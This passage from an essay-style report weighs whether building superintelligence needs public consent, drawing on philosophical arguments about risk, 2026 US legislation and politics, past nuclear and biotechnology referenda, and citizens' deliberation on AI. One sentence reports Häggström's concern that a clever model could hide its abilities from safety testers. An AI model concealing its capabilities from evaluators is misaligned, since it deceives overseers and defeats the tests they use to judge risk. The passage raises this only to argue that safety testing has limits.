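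Buchak treats an attitude to risk as a person's judgment about how to pursue her goals when the outcome is uncertain. A cautious person cares more about securing a decent worst outcome than an excellent best one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that if this judgment doesn't reflect what is good for her, someone looking after her interests has little reason to follow it. If it does, they see a different problem, which they illustrate with a choice between two policies.

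| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann gets a small benefit, Bob a large one | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her a small benefit, while the second gives her a 98% chance of a small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. Bob will probably get nothing under either policy, so he prefers the first, which gives him a 1% chance of a large benefit, to the second, which gives him a 2% chance of a small one. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. But an impartial planner who doesn't care which person gets which benefit should find the policies equally good. Under both, there is a 1% chance that one person gets a small benefit and the other a large one, and a 99% chance that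 one gets a small benefit and the other nothing. If these preferences showed what was good for Ann and Bob, the first policy would be better for each of them but no better overall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh prefer to conclude that attitudes to risk do not show what is good for people, though they admit that one could reject this kind of impartiality instead.

The exception matters a great deal for AI, because a democratic government deciding whether to allow the machine would be acting for the people it represents, and so those people's caution could count. Medical practice is also a reason to doubt the broader claim, since a surgeon must respect a patient's refusal even when refusing is bad for her.

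Pettigrew supports his view with the case of a hiker leading a roped party in bad weather. The leader can't consult the others but knows that a few of them would rather turn back than risk serious harm for a great view. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back out of respect for the more cautious hikers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to explain this by a duty to avoid significant risks of harm that people haven't consented to, though they don't claim that this duty exists. Both explanations give a reason not to run the machine without asking people.

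Giving weight to future people's attitudes to risk is much harder, since today's choices affect who will be born and how cautious they will be. A generation that grows up safe and long-lived because of the machine might be more willing to take risks than one that grows up without it. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes gives acceptable results when a choice changes the population.

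Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that a risk-averse rule can favour hastening extinction, because a surviving humanity might face a long and miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that working directly against threats such as permanent tyranny and war may be better. They also warn that rushing towards advanced AI to bring about extinction could leave people alive but powerless.

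### When people disagree

Suppose 60% of people want to run the machine and 40%, or 3.2 billion people, refuse. People who lose an ordinary vote can try to reverse it later, and sometimes they can move away. If the machine fails, the people who refused will die, with no chance to reverse the decision and no possibility of compensation. Hansson's right protects any of them for whom the gamble is a bad exchange. A contractualist who counted only expected years of life would overrule them, whether they were 40% of humanity or 4%.

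One person should probably not be able to deny everyone else a cure that carries a one in a trillion risk. At 1%, though, people who refuse are asking for a normal kind of protection. A British regulator already treats a much smaller yearly risk of death from a chemical plant as intolerable for its neighbours, even if most of the town would accept it.

Wong describes a proposal that geoengineering decisions are legitimate if made by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing government represents everyone superintelligence would affect. Even if one did, a majority vote would not settle whether imposing a 1% risk of death violates the rights of people who refused it.

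Suppose 60% refuse and 40% want the machine. One of the 40% is a woman with a fatal disease who would gladly accept a 50% risk. She might find a surgeon willing to try an operation that endangers only her, but running the machine would endanger everyone. The majority's refusal leaves her with the life she would have had without the machine, and a claim to treatment does not normally include a right to endanger strangers.

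Her position is stronger if refusing is also dangerous. If the machine would have prevented a deadly pandemic, the majority's refusal has exposed her to a risk she did not accept. The majority can at least reconsider next year, which nobody could do after extinction, but she may not live that long. If they keep refusing, they owe her a serious search for safer ways to find a cure, such as narrower medical software, and a fixed date for deciding again.

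## Whether AI development should wait for democratic consent

No government has yet asked its citizens whether companies may build superintelligence. Whether governments should ask depends partly on what would count as asking. In its weakest sense, democratic consent means that elected bodies could stop development but have not. American AI companies have only this kind of consent. Stronger forms of consent could be a specific law that permits development on stated terms, a popular vote, or, because extinction would affect every country, agreement among many states.

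### Those who want to ask first

Häggström thinks AI companies need the collective consent of the population, though he rejects giving every individual a veto. Besides the risk of extinction, he expects AI to upend every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society even if the companies succeed, which seems to him unjust without clear democratic consent. He wants AI risk to be at the centre of election campaigns and voters to be well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He does not ask for a separate vote on AI, so a parliament elected after such a campaign could presumably decide.

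In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until building it has "strong public buy-in". By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute objects that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

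The one-sentence Statement does not define "buy-in", so one signatory could be thinking of a referendum and another of a run of favourable polls. The scientific condition also changes what the public would be asked. If scientists already agreed that superintelligence would be safe, voters would be deciding whether they wanted the world it would create, not whether to accept a 2% chance of dying for it. The Statement is therefore stricter than a demand for consent alone, because it would stop even a willing majority from taking a large risk. Häggström's proposal seems to leave that choice to informed voters.

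Senator Bernie Sanders has complained repeatedly that nobody asked the public about AI. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he writes that a handful of billionaires have developed it "with virtually no democratic input". On 3 September 2026 he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that Americans and "people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future.

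Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems while it lasted.

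It is less clear what the ban would cover. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a wider definition that includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say the best current models already do. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a capacity to deceive humans. People who support the ban with a future machine in mind might be surprised to lose software they already use.

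Sanders wants the public to decide, but his bill gives the public no later opportunity to approve superintelligence. Congress would ban it on people's behalf, and a later majority that wanted it would have to repeal the ban. Officials in the new department would decide which other advanced systems to approve. An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on 25 March, comes closer to making a specific law the condition for going ahead. It would stop data centres from being built "until legislation is enacted" that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

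### Those who want to slow down by other means

Some of the people building AI want to slow it down through agreements among companies and governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. None of these steps requires the public's permission. The Blaze reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, agreed with Amodei that it was time to pace development.

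In July, more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Sanders quoted the warning when he announced his bill, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The warning appears to come from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter whose signatories also want governments and companies to slow AI development. The passage he quoted is about losing control of AI and does not mention consent.

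Slower development could make consent easier to obtain later. Evaluators inside a company could publish findings that voters now lack, and voters would have more time to hear the arguments. But evaluators and executives could also end up deciding for everyone. They might agree that the risk of extinction had fallen to 1% and decide without the public that this was low enough, even though judging what risk is acceptable requires no expertise in AI.

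### Those who reject a brake

Donald Trump opposes a ban and any compulsory slowdown. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. In June, Trump also created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

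On 29 September the president signed a White House accord on superintelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It gives the public no way to refuse a risk that a company has decided to take, though a supporter could say that an elected president obtained these promises for the public.

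### Elected governments already speak for the public

Voters elected Trump and Congress, and neither has stopped the AI companies. Most public decisions get no closer to consent than this. The public doesn't vote on new drugs or airliners, but legislatures require companies to get approval before selling them, so a manufacturer can't treat government inaction as permission. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

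Inaction by Congress is also weak evidence of approval, because a majority can object and still fail to pass a law. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump can still veto any federal AI law (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Even if every Democrat supported a ban and every member voted, overriding his veto would take as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

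In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act. But the result combines AI with data centres, and people who voted for local limits on data centres were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Six weeks before the election, Sanders was still urging candidates to "start talking about it now", as Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

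Technology donors spent heavily on the campaign. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Musk alone spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races there. So the industry did not simply buy the result. But many Democrats campaigned against Big Tech's influence, and a voter could agree with them about that without having any view on extinction risk.

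Voters also judge governments largely after the fact, letting them try something and removing them if the result is bad. This makes it tolerable to take voters' silence as consent in ordinary politics, but after an extinction nobody would be left to punish the government. The appeal to elected governments is therefore a good argument for letting a legislature decide in advance, by a specific law, rather than for treating silence as consent.

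### One country's voters cannot consent for the world

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If all of them accepted a 1% risk of extinction, more than 7.6 billion other people would still not have agreed to it. This is a reason not to treat any national law or referendum as permission to build superintelligence.

Voters in one country would need everyone else's agreement to accept the risk of extinction, but this objection counts much less against a national refusal. A country that forbids its companies to build superintelligence does not expose foreigners to that risk, though it may deprive them of cures. Its voters can therefore refuse without claiming to speak for everyone.

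Sanders's bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and would also use export controls. Even a treaty would be an imperfect form of public consent, because many of the governments that might sign it have never won a free election. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down might be enough to reduce the danger. But the two countries have less than a quarter of the world's population, so an agreement between them to go ahead would leave out most of the people at risk.

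### Waiting costs lives

If superintelligence could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million preventable deaths. A delay just to hold a vote would not make AI safer, so no reduction in risk would offset those deaths. This would be a powerful objection to waiting for consent if a safe superintelligence were ready and lacked only public approval.

Safety research would take time anyway, and a country could hold its debate while researchers worked. If the research takes five years and an informed public decision takes two, the decision need not add any delay. The people who might die waiting can also take part. They should hear Bostrom's case for hurrying, which may persuade them to vote yes or to vote soon, but it doesn't justify deciding without them.

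The objection is strongest against a permanent ban, which could block the cures even after scientists learned how to build superintelligence safely. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for "medical breakthroughs". But under the pause as The Standard describes it, a hospital could not have a large model fine-tuned to read its scans, and a company could not retrain one to correct a dangerous fault. The prohibition in the Statement could at least end once its two conditions were met.

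### A rival will build it anyway

One of the main arguments against sweeping American restrictions is that China would continue developing AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* makes a broader argument, calling the Statement's proposed prohibition a futile and potentially dangerous attempt to halt technological progress.

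The strength of this argument depends on what the rival would do. Suppose a superintelligence carried a 10% risk of extinction whether the United States or China built it. If China were certain to build one after the United States stopped, an American ban would leave the risk at 10%. If there were an even chance that China would stop too, the ban would cut the risk to 5%. But if Chinese developers were less careful and their version carried a 30% risk, the ban would raise the risk to 15%, even with the same chance that China would stop. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about a national ban because they have different views of China.

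Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead of China in AI weakens his case for hurrying, because a country with a large lead can take time for a public decision and still be ahead. He could answer that nobody knows how quickly the lead would shrink, or that a Chinese victory would be a disaster even if everyone survived it.

Some company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. A month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both remarks appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If they meant it, the worry that rivals won't slow down is a reason to seek agreement among states.

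Sanders compares such an agreement to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse Sanders's ban and wants a "more measured approach", but he too has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Verification may be harder than it was for missiles, which inspectors could count, because an inspector in a data centre would have to find out what the computers were being used for.

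A rival's plans may justify taking a risk, but they don't mean the public has consented to it. A taxi driver who jumps the bridge to stay ahead of another taxi may have a reason that his passengers would accept, but he could still ask them first.

### The public does not know enough

Most voters know little about how AI works, and Häggström largely concedes this when he asks for a well-informed electorate. But somebody would then have to decide when voters know enough. A company could postpone a vote indefinitely by calling the public ignorant, and an opponent of AI could reject a yes vote on the same grounds.

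A common reply is that researchers are better placed than voters to estimate the probability of extinction, but have no special authority to decide what probability is worth accepting. The two conditions in the Statement roughly follow this division of roles. But researchers' estimates still differ too widely to provide a reliable probability.

Häggström doubts that the companies' safety tests will establish whether a model is safe. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. Voters would therefore have no reliable estimate of the risk, however hard they studied. Neither do the executives who now make the decision, although they know much more about the technology. If nobody knows the odds, whoever decides has a reason to be careful about going ahead.

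Lack of knowledge is a stronger objection to a popular vote than to a specific law. Legislators can question witnesses, pay for advice and spend months on the details, while most voters have less time because of their jobs and families. Lack of knowledge also does little to justify treating silence as consent, since people who have never heard of a risk can hardly have decided to accept it.

### Nobody voted on earlier technologies

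Nobody asked the public to approve the printing press or the internet, and both turned out well enough that few people wish they had been stopped. The public has rarely been asked to approve a new technology, although a few countries have held referendums on nuclear power.

But the printing press and the internet spread gradually, and governments could change the rules as problems appeared. The 1945 nuclear test is a closer comparison to superintelligence in terms of what the people responsible feared, and they did not hold a vote. They were working in secret during a world war, though, so their conduct is a poor model for private companies in peacetime.

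Governments have put some technologies under strict legal control without a referendum. For example, private companies are barred in advance from building nuclear bombs, and Sanders's office compares the prison terms in his bill with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This history gives some support to the view that a popular vote on AI would be an unusual demand, but it doesn't support the same objection to a specific law.

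### What legislatures have done

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law permitting or forbidding superintelligence. The table shows how far the United States has progressed toward each form of consent and each form's main weakness.

| Form of consent | Main weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No objection from elected bodies | A majority may object and still fail to pass a law | Congress has not stopped development |
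| A specific law | It binds one country, and rivals may continue | Bills to ban superintelligence are in committee in both chambers |
| A popular vote | Voters may lack the knowledge or time to judge | Local votes on data centres only |
| Agreement among many states | It is hard to verify, and many governments are unelected | No agreement to permit or ban superintelligence |

Sources differ on how many of the local data-centre measures passed. Landes gives about 33 of roughly 45, while The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* gives 46 of the 47 that had been decided. By either count, a large majority of the communities that voted wanted restrictions, but no ballot included a question about superintelligence.

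The Sanders and Casar bills will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1". Less sweeping bills have also made slow progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that only one of the responsible committee's 28 members had cosponsored a September 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI risks.

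Other lawmakers are working on oversight. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. Better incident reports would help voters learn what risks they face, but would not let Congress or the public decide whether to accept those risks.

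Congress cannot negotiate with China, but it controls federal spending. The Standard suggests that lawmakers could push the White House into talks on AI safety by attaching conditions to federal funding or to the annual defence bill. Trump could veto that bill too, although rejecting the whole defence bill would be harder than rejecting a ban on superintelligence.

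## What referenda and citizens' assemblies can settle

The United States has never held a national referendum, so Americans are unlikely to vote directly on superintelligence. But several European countries have held referenda on technologies that many of their citizens feared. The earliest was nearly 50 years ago, so we can see what became of the decision.

### Votes on nuclear power and genetic engineering

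| Vote | What voters decided | Turnout | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to allow nuclear power, and so the start-up of the Zwentendorf plant | 64% | 50.5% no | The plant never ran |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for ending nuclear power to follow | About 75% | 39.1%, 38.7% and 18.9% | A phase-out by 2010, which the government dropped in 2009 |
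| Italy, November 1987 | Whether to repeal three provisions that helped nuclear power | 65% | Large majorities for repeal | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Switzerland, June 1998 | Whether to ban research on genetically modified animals, among other things | 41% | 66.7% no | Research continued |
| Italy, June 2011 | Whether to repeal a law allowing new nuclear plants | About 57% | About 94% yes | The government gave up its plans for reactors |

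Austria's parliament voted unanimously to order the country's first nuclear plant. In 1976 the government began a campaign to inform Austrians about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign set off a public argument, and large demonstrations against the plant followed. By 1978 the plant was ready to start, but voters rejected it in a referendum that year by 30,068 votes out of almost 3.2 million. Some of them may have voted no for reasons other than nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed, and his party easily won the election the following year.

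Some Austrian politicians kept trying to lift the ban that parliament passed after the referendum, until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended most of these attempts. In 1997 parliament voted unanimously to stay free of nuclear power, so opinion had moved towards the side that barely won the referendum.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States. All three options on the ballot would end nuclear power eventually, so people who wanted more than the 12 reactors then running or planned had no option to vote for. Options 1 and 2 would both let those 12 reactors run. They differed mainly in that option 2 also called for more public ownership of power plants and higher taxes on profits from hydroelectricity. Option 3 would close the running reactors within ten years. Option 2 beat option 3 by 0.4 percentage points. A campaigner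 could truthfully report that 58% had voted to let the 12 reactors run, or that 97% had voted to give up nuclear power eventually.

All the parties in the Swedish parliament had promised to follow the result, but they still had to decide what it meant. Policy eventually came closest to option 1, the least popular. In 2009 the government agreed to let new reactors replace old ones, and in 2023 parliament changed its target of fully renewable electricity to one that allows nuclear power. Neither change followed a second referendum. But by 2023 opinion polls found that more Swedes supported new reactors than opposed them, so the reversal does not seem to have gone against public opinion.

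In 1987 Italians voted to repeal three legal provisions, which let a national committee choose sites when regions failed to, paid towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. The referendum didn't ask whether to close the country's nuclear plants, but governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and planned up to ten reactors. Italians voted on nuclear power again in June 2011, three months after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan.

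The 94% in that vote exaggerates how far Italians agreed. A repeal counts only if more than half the electorate takes part, so people who wanted nuclear power had a better chance of winning by staying home than by voting no. With turnout at about 57%, only around half of all registered voters backed the repeal. The same ballot included a question about a legal privilege of Berlusconi's, which probably attracted some people who cared little about reactors. In 2025, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

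A turnout rule can cancel even a lopsided result. In October 2008, 91% of the Lithuanians who voted wanted to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running, but the referendum failed because only 48% of the electorate took part and the rule required half. The government had in any case promised to close the plant when Lithuania joined the European Union.

In Switzerland, scientists and drug companies campaigned strongly against a proposed ban on research with genetically modified animals, and two thirds of voters rejected it. Seven years later, the Swiss approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended. Voters had not necessarily changed their minds, because a person can support medical research on modified mice and still oppose growing modified maize.

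### A citizens' board in Cambridge

Most referendum voters spend little time on the question they are voting on, while a small group of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent about 100 hours on a single question.

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms. Some supporters hoped it would lead to a cure for cancer. Opponents, who also included eminent scientists, feared that a modified microbe might escape and infect the city. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that after two public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 to halt the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the halt by three months, and it asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

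Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also decided against a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject but had no settled view of it.

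Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the panel's members, including the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun, a former mayor and a university researcher in environmental policy. Sullivan called them laymen, but several knew a good deal about health or city politics. He also picked them himself, whereas the organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members by lot.

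Cambridge Day (2026), which counts only seven members, reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

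The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made those rules law. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their staff, test modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among workers. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one outside member. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Breaking the rules could cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments.

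The council passed the ordinance 9–0, seven months after it had split 5–4 over the halt, but the unanimity was partly superficial. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had demanded "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, voted for the board's rules only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed. He also filed an affidavit to record his opposition, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Still, the board won respect on both sides. The Harvard Crimson quoted praise for it from George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research.

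Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from this research in 50 years, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. The lack of a crisis doesn't prove that the board judged the danger correctly, because a city that takes a moderate risk will usually avoid one too. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early experiments, told The Harvard Crimson that almost everyone worried about accidents and ignored the possibility that people might use the technique as a weapon.

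The Cambridge rules also depended on enforcement after the work had begun. An inspector could close a laboratory that became careless, and if there was an accident, other cities could learn from it. A board that approved a superintelligence would have to get its conditions right beforehand.

### Deliberation on AI

Organised deliberation on AI has so far dealt mainly with how chatbots should behave and how governments should regulate them. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same survey before and after reading briefing material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Most participants in this poll thought it acceptable for chatbots to act like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.

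Anthropic published a different kind of exercise the same month, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted online on one another's proposals. The company then trained a test model on the result. The participants did not meet to discuss the rules, so the exercise did not test whether discussion would have changed their minds.

Smaller groups have had more time to deliberate. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote recommendations. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought together 11 members of the public around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

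None of these four groups had to decide how much risk of extinction to accept. Their work suggests that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and agree on rules, but we still don't know whether deliberation would make them more or less willing to accept such a risk.

Some people want assemblies that could take up larger questions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. She thinks slogans will not slow the development of dangerously powerful AI, but that such an assembly could. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign, whose interim secretariat is Connected by Data, calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

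An assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lottery from the world's population would have about 180 members from India, 40 from the United States and two or three from Malawi. A larger assembly is more likely to reflect the majority's view. Suppose 55% of humanity would refuse a certain risk after hearing the evidence. There would be about a 13% chance that most members of a random assembly of 100 would accept it, but less than a 0.1% chance with an assembly of 1,000.

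An assembly's conclusions also depend on who prepares its evidence. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. AI experts from government and industry would compile the material for their three-month briefing. Companies would have to adopt one of the constitutions to win federal contracts, but could decline and keep building. The council could therefore influence how a superintelligence behaves, but not whether anyone may build one. A council deciding whether to allow superintelligence would need a briefing from people with less at stake, or from both sides, as in Cambridge.

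### The data-centre votes of 2026

The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. These were not votes on extinction risk. Many of the measures capped data centres' electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, and some applied only for a period such as 180 days. Such a limit applies equally to a film-streaming service and an AI company. Voters worried mainly about local problems such as utility bills. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% voted for a ban, but a leading campaigner there said she did not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

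The one defeat for restrictions shows how much a ballot's wording and the likely consequences of a vote can matter. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow projects like the large data centre already going up there. A councillor told The Straits Times (*US midterms*, 2026) that if the measure had passed, the developer might have tried to take its site out of the town, along with the tax revenue. Residents could have ended up living beside the data centre without benefiting from it. Michael Swartz, who had led the campaign for the measure, said "even I would've voted no" given the town's description of it on the ballot.

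### What a vote cannot settle

The list of options on a ballot can decide the result. Suppose 40% of voters want companies to build superintelligence now, 35% want them to wait ten years and 25% want a permanent ban. If each person picks one option, building now wins, although 60% of people voted for something else. But if ban supporters would rather wait than build now, waiting would beat building now by 60% to 40% in a direct contest. Letting people rank the options would reveal this. Sweden's ballot had a different fault, because it left out an option some voters wanted.

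A recent accident can also change the result. Italy's nuclear votes came 18 months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima. Voters may be right to learn from a disaster, but neither plant was much like those Italy had or planned, and Italy rarely has tsunamis as large as Fukushima's. Austria voted against nuclear power four months before Three Mile Island, so people can refuse a technology without a recent accident. A vote on superintelligence soon after a large AI-run cyberattack might produce a bigger majority for a ban, even if the attack had little to do with extinction. After several years without a serious incident, voters might worry too little about the risk.

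Voters can usually control only what happens where they live. When Chernobyl's reactor exploded, radioactive dust fell on Austria, whose citizens had voted more than seven years earlier not to start their own reactor. Barbara Ackermann, a Cambridge councillor, said the city could not stop recombinant DNA research because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Her remark is an argument for agreements between places rather than relying on a single local ban. Cambridge's rules could still be useful, though, since the city controlled the Harvard and MIT laboratories on its own territory.

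One vote also cannot settle every question that comes up later. The Cambridge board had considered university research, and in 1980 the council had to reactivate it to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The Swiss have voted on nuclear power many times. They refused to rule out new plants in 1984, approved a ten-year halt to new plants in 1990, declined to extend it in 2003, and accepted a ban on new plants in 2017.

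AI companies release new models far more often than countries build reactors, so a separate referendum on each model would be impractical. Voters could instead approve a limit on the total risk, and a regulator would have to refuse further releases once earlier ones had used it up. This works only if someone can estimate the risk of each release precisely, which nobody can do yet. Voters could also give approval that expires, so that companies have to ask again. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports a similar choice about public money in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% of voters supported requiring voter approval for large tax-financing districts, which can fund data centres.

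Sweden could change its policy in 2009, but nobody could reverse a yes vote that had ended in extinction. This is a reason to make approval harder than refusal, for example by requiring two yes votes a year apart. If opinion were so evenly divided that each vote was a coin toss, the proposal would pass a quarter of the time instead of half. People who want to go ahead could fairly object that such a rule gives their opponents' votes more weight. Whether the rule is worth that unfairness depends on how much worse extinction is than a delay.

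A majority vote also doesn't show how large a risk is. The 50.5% vote in Austria doesn't measure the probability of an accident at Zwentendorf. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is more likely than not to be right and all of them judge independently. With 1,001 independent voters, the majority is right about 74% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 26% of the time if each has a 49% chance. In the second case, adding more voters makes the majority less reliable. We don't know which case describes the public's judgment of superintelligence, and voters who follow the same news don't judge independently.

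### What a vote offers that a poll cannot

In November 1978 Austrians rejected nuclear power in a referendum by less than one percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people could not have shown which side was ahead, because its margin of error would have been about three points. The referendum still produced a decision, and within six weeks parliament had banned nuclear power, leaving a finished power station idle. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, even though at least one was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

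Not every vote binds a government like this. Sweden's was only advisory. State law often protects data-centre projects that already have approval, according to the National Law Review, so a vote can come too late to affect them. But some votes are hard for politicians to undo. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that a Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift it.

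A vote also gives people time to hear arguments before they answer, whereas someone who answers an online poll about extinction may never have heard the other side. During the halt in Cambridge, Harvard scientists set up counters in the street to talk to residents and brought city council representatives into their laboratories. Supporters and opponents of the research each had a booth at a local market. Campaigns can be badly unbalanced. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the November measures. The companies still lost nearly all of those votes.

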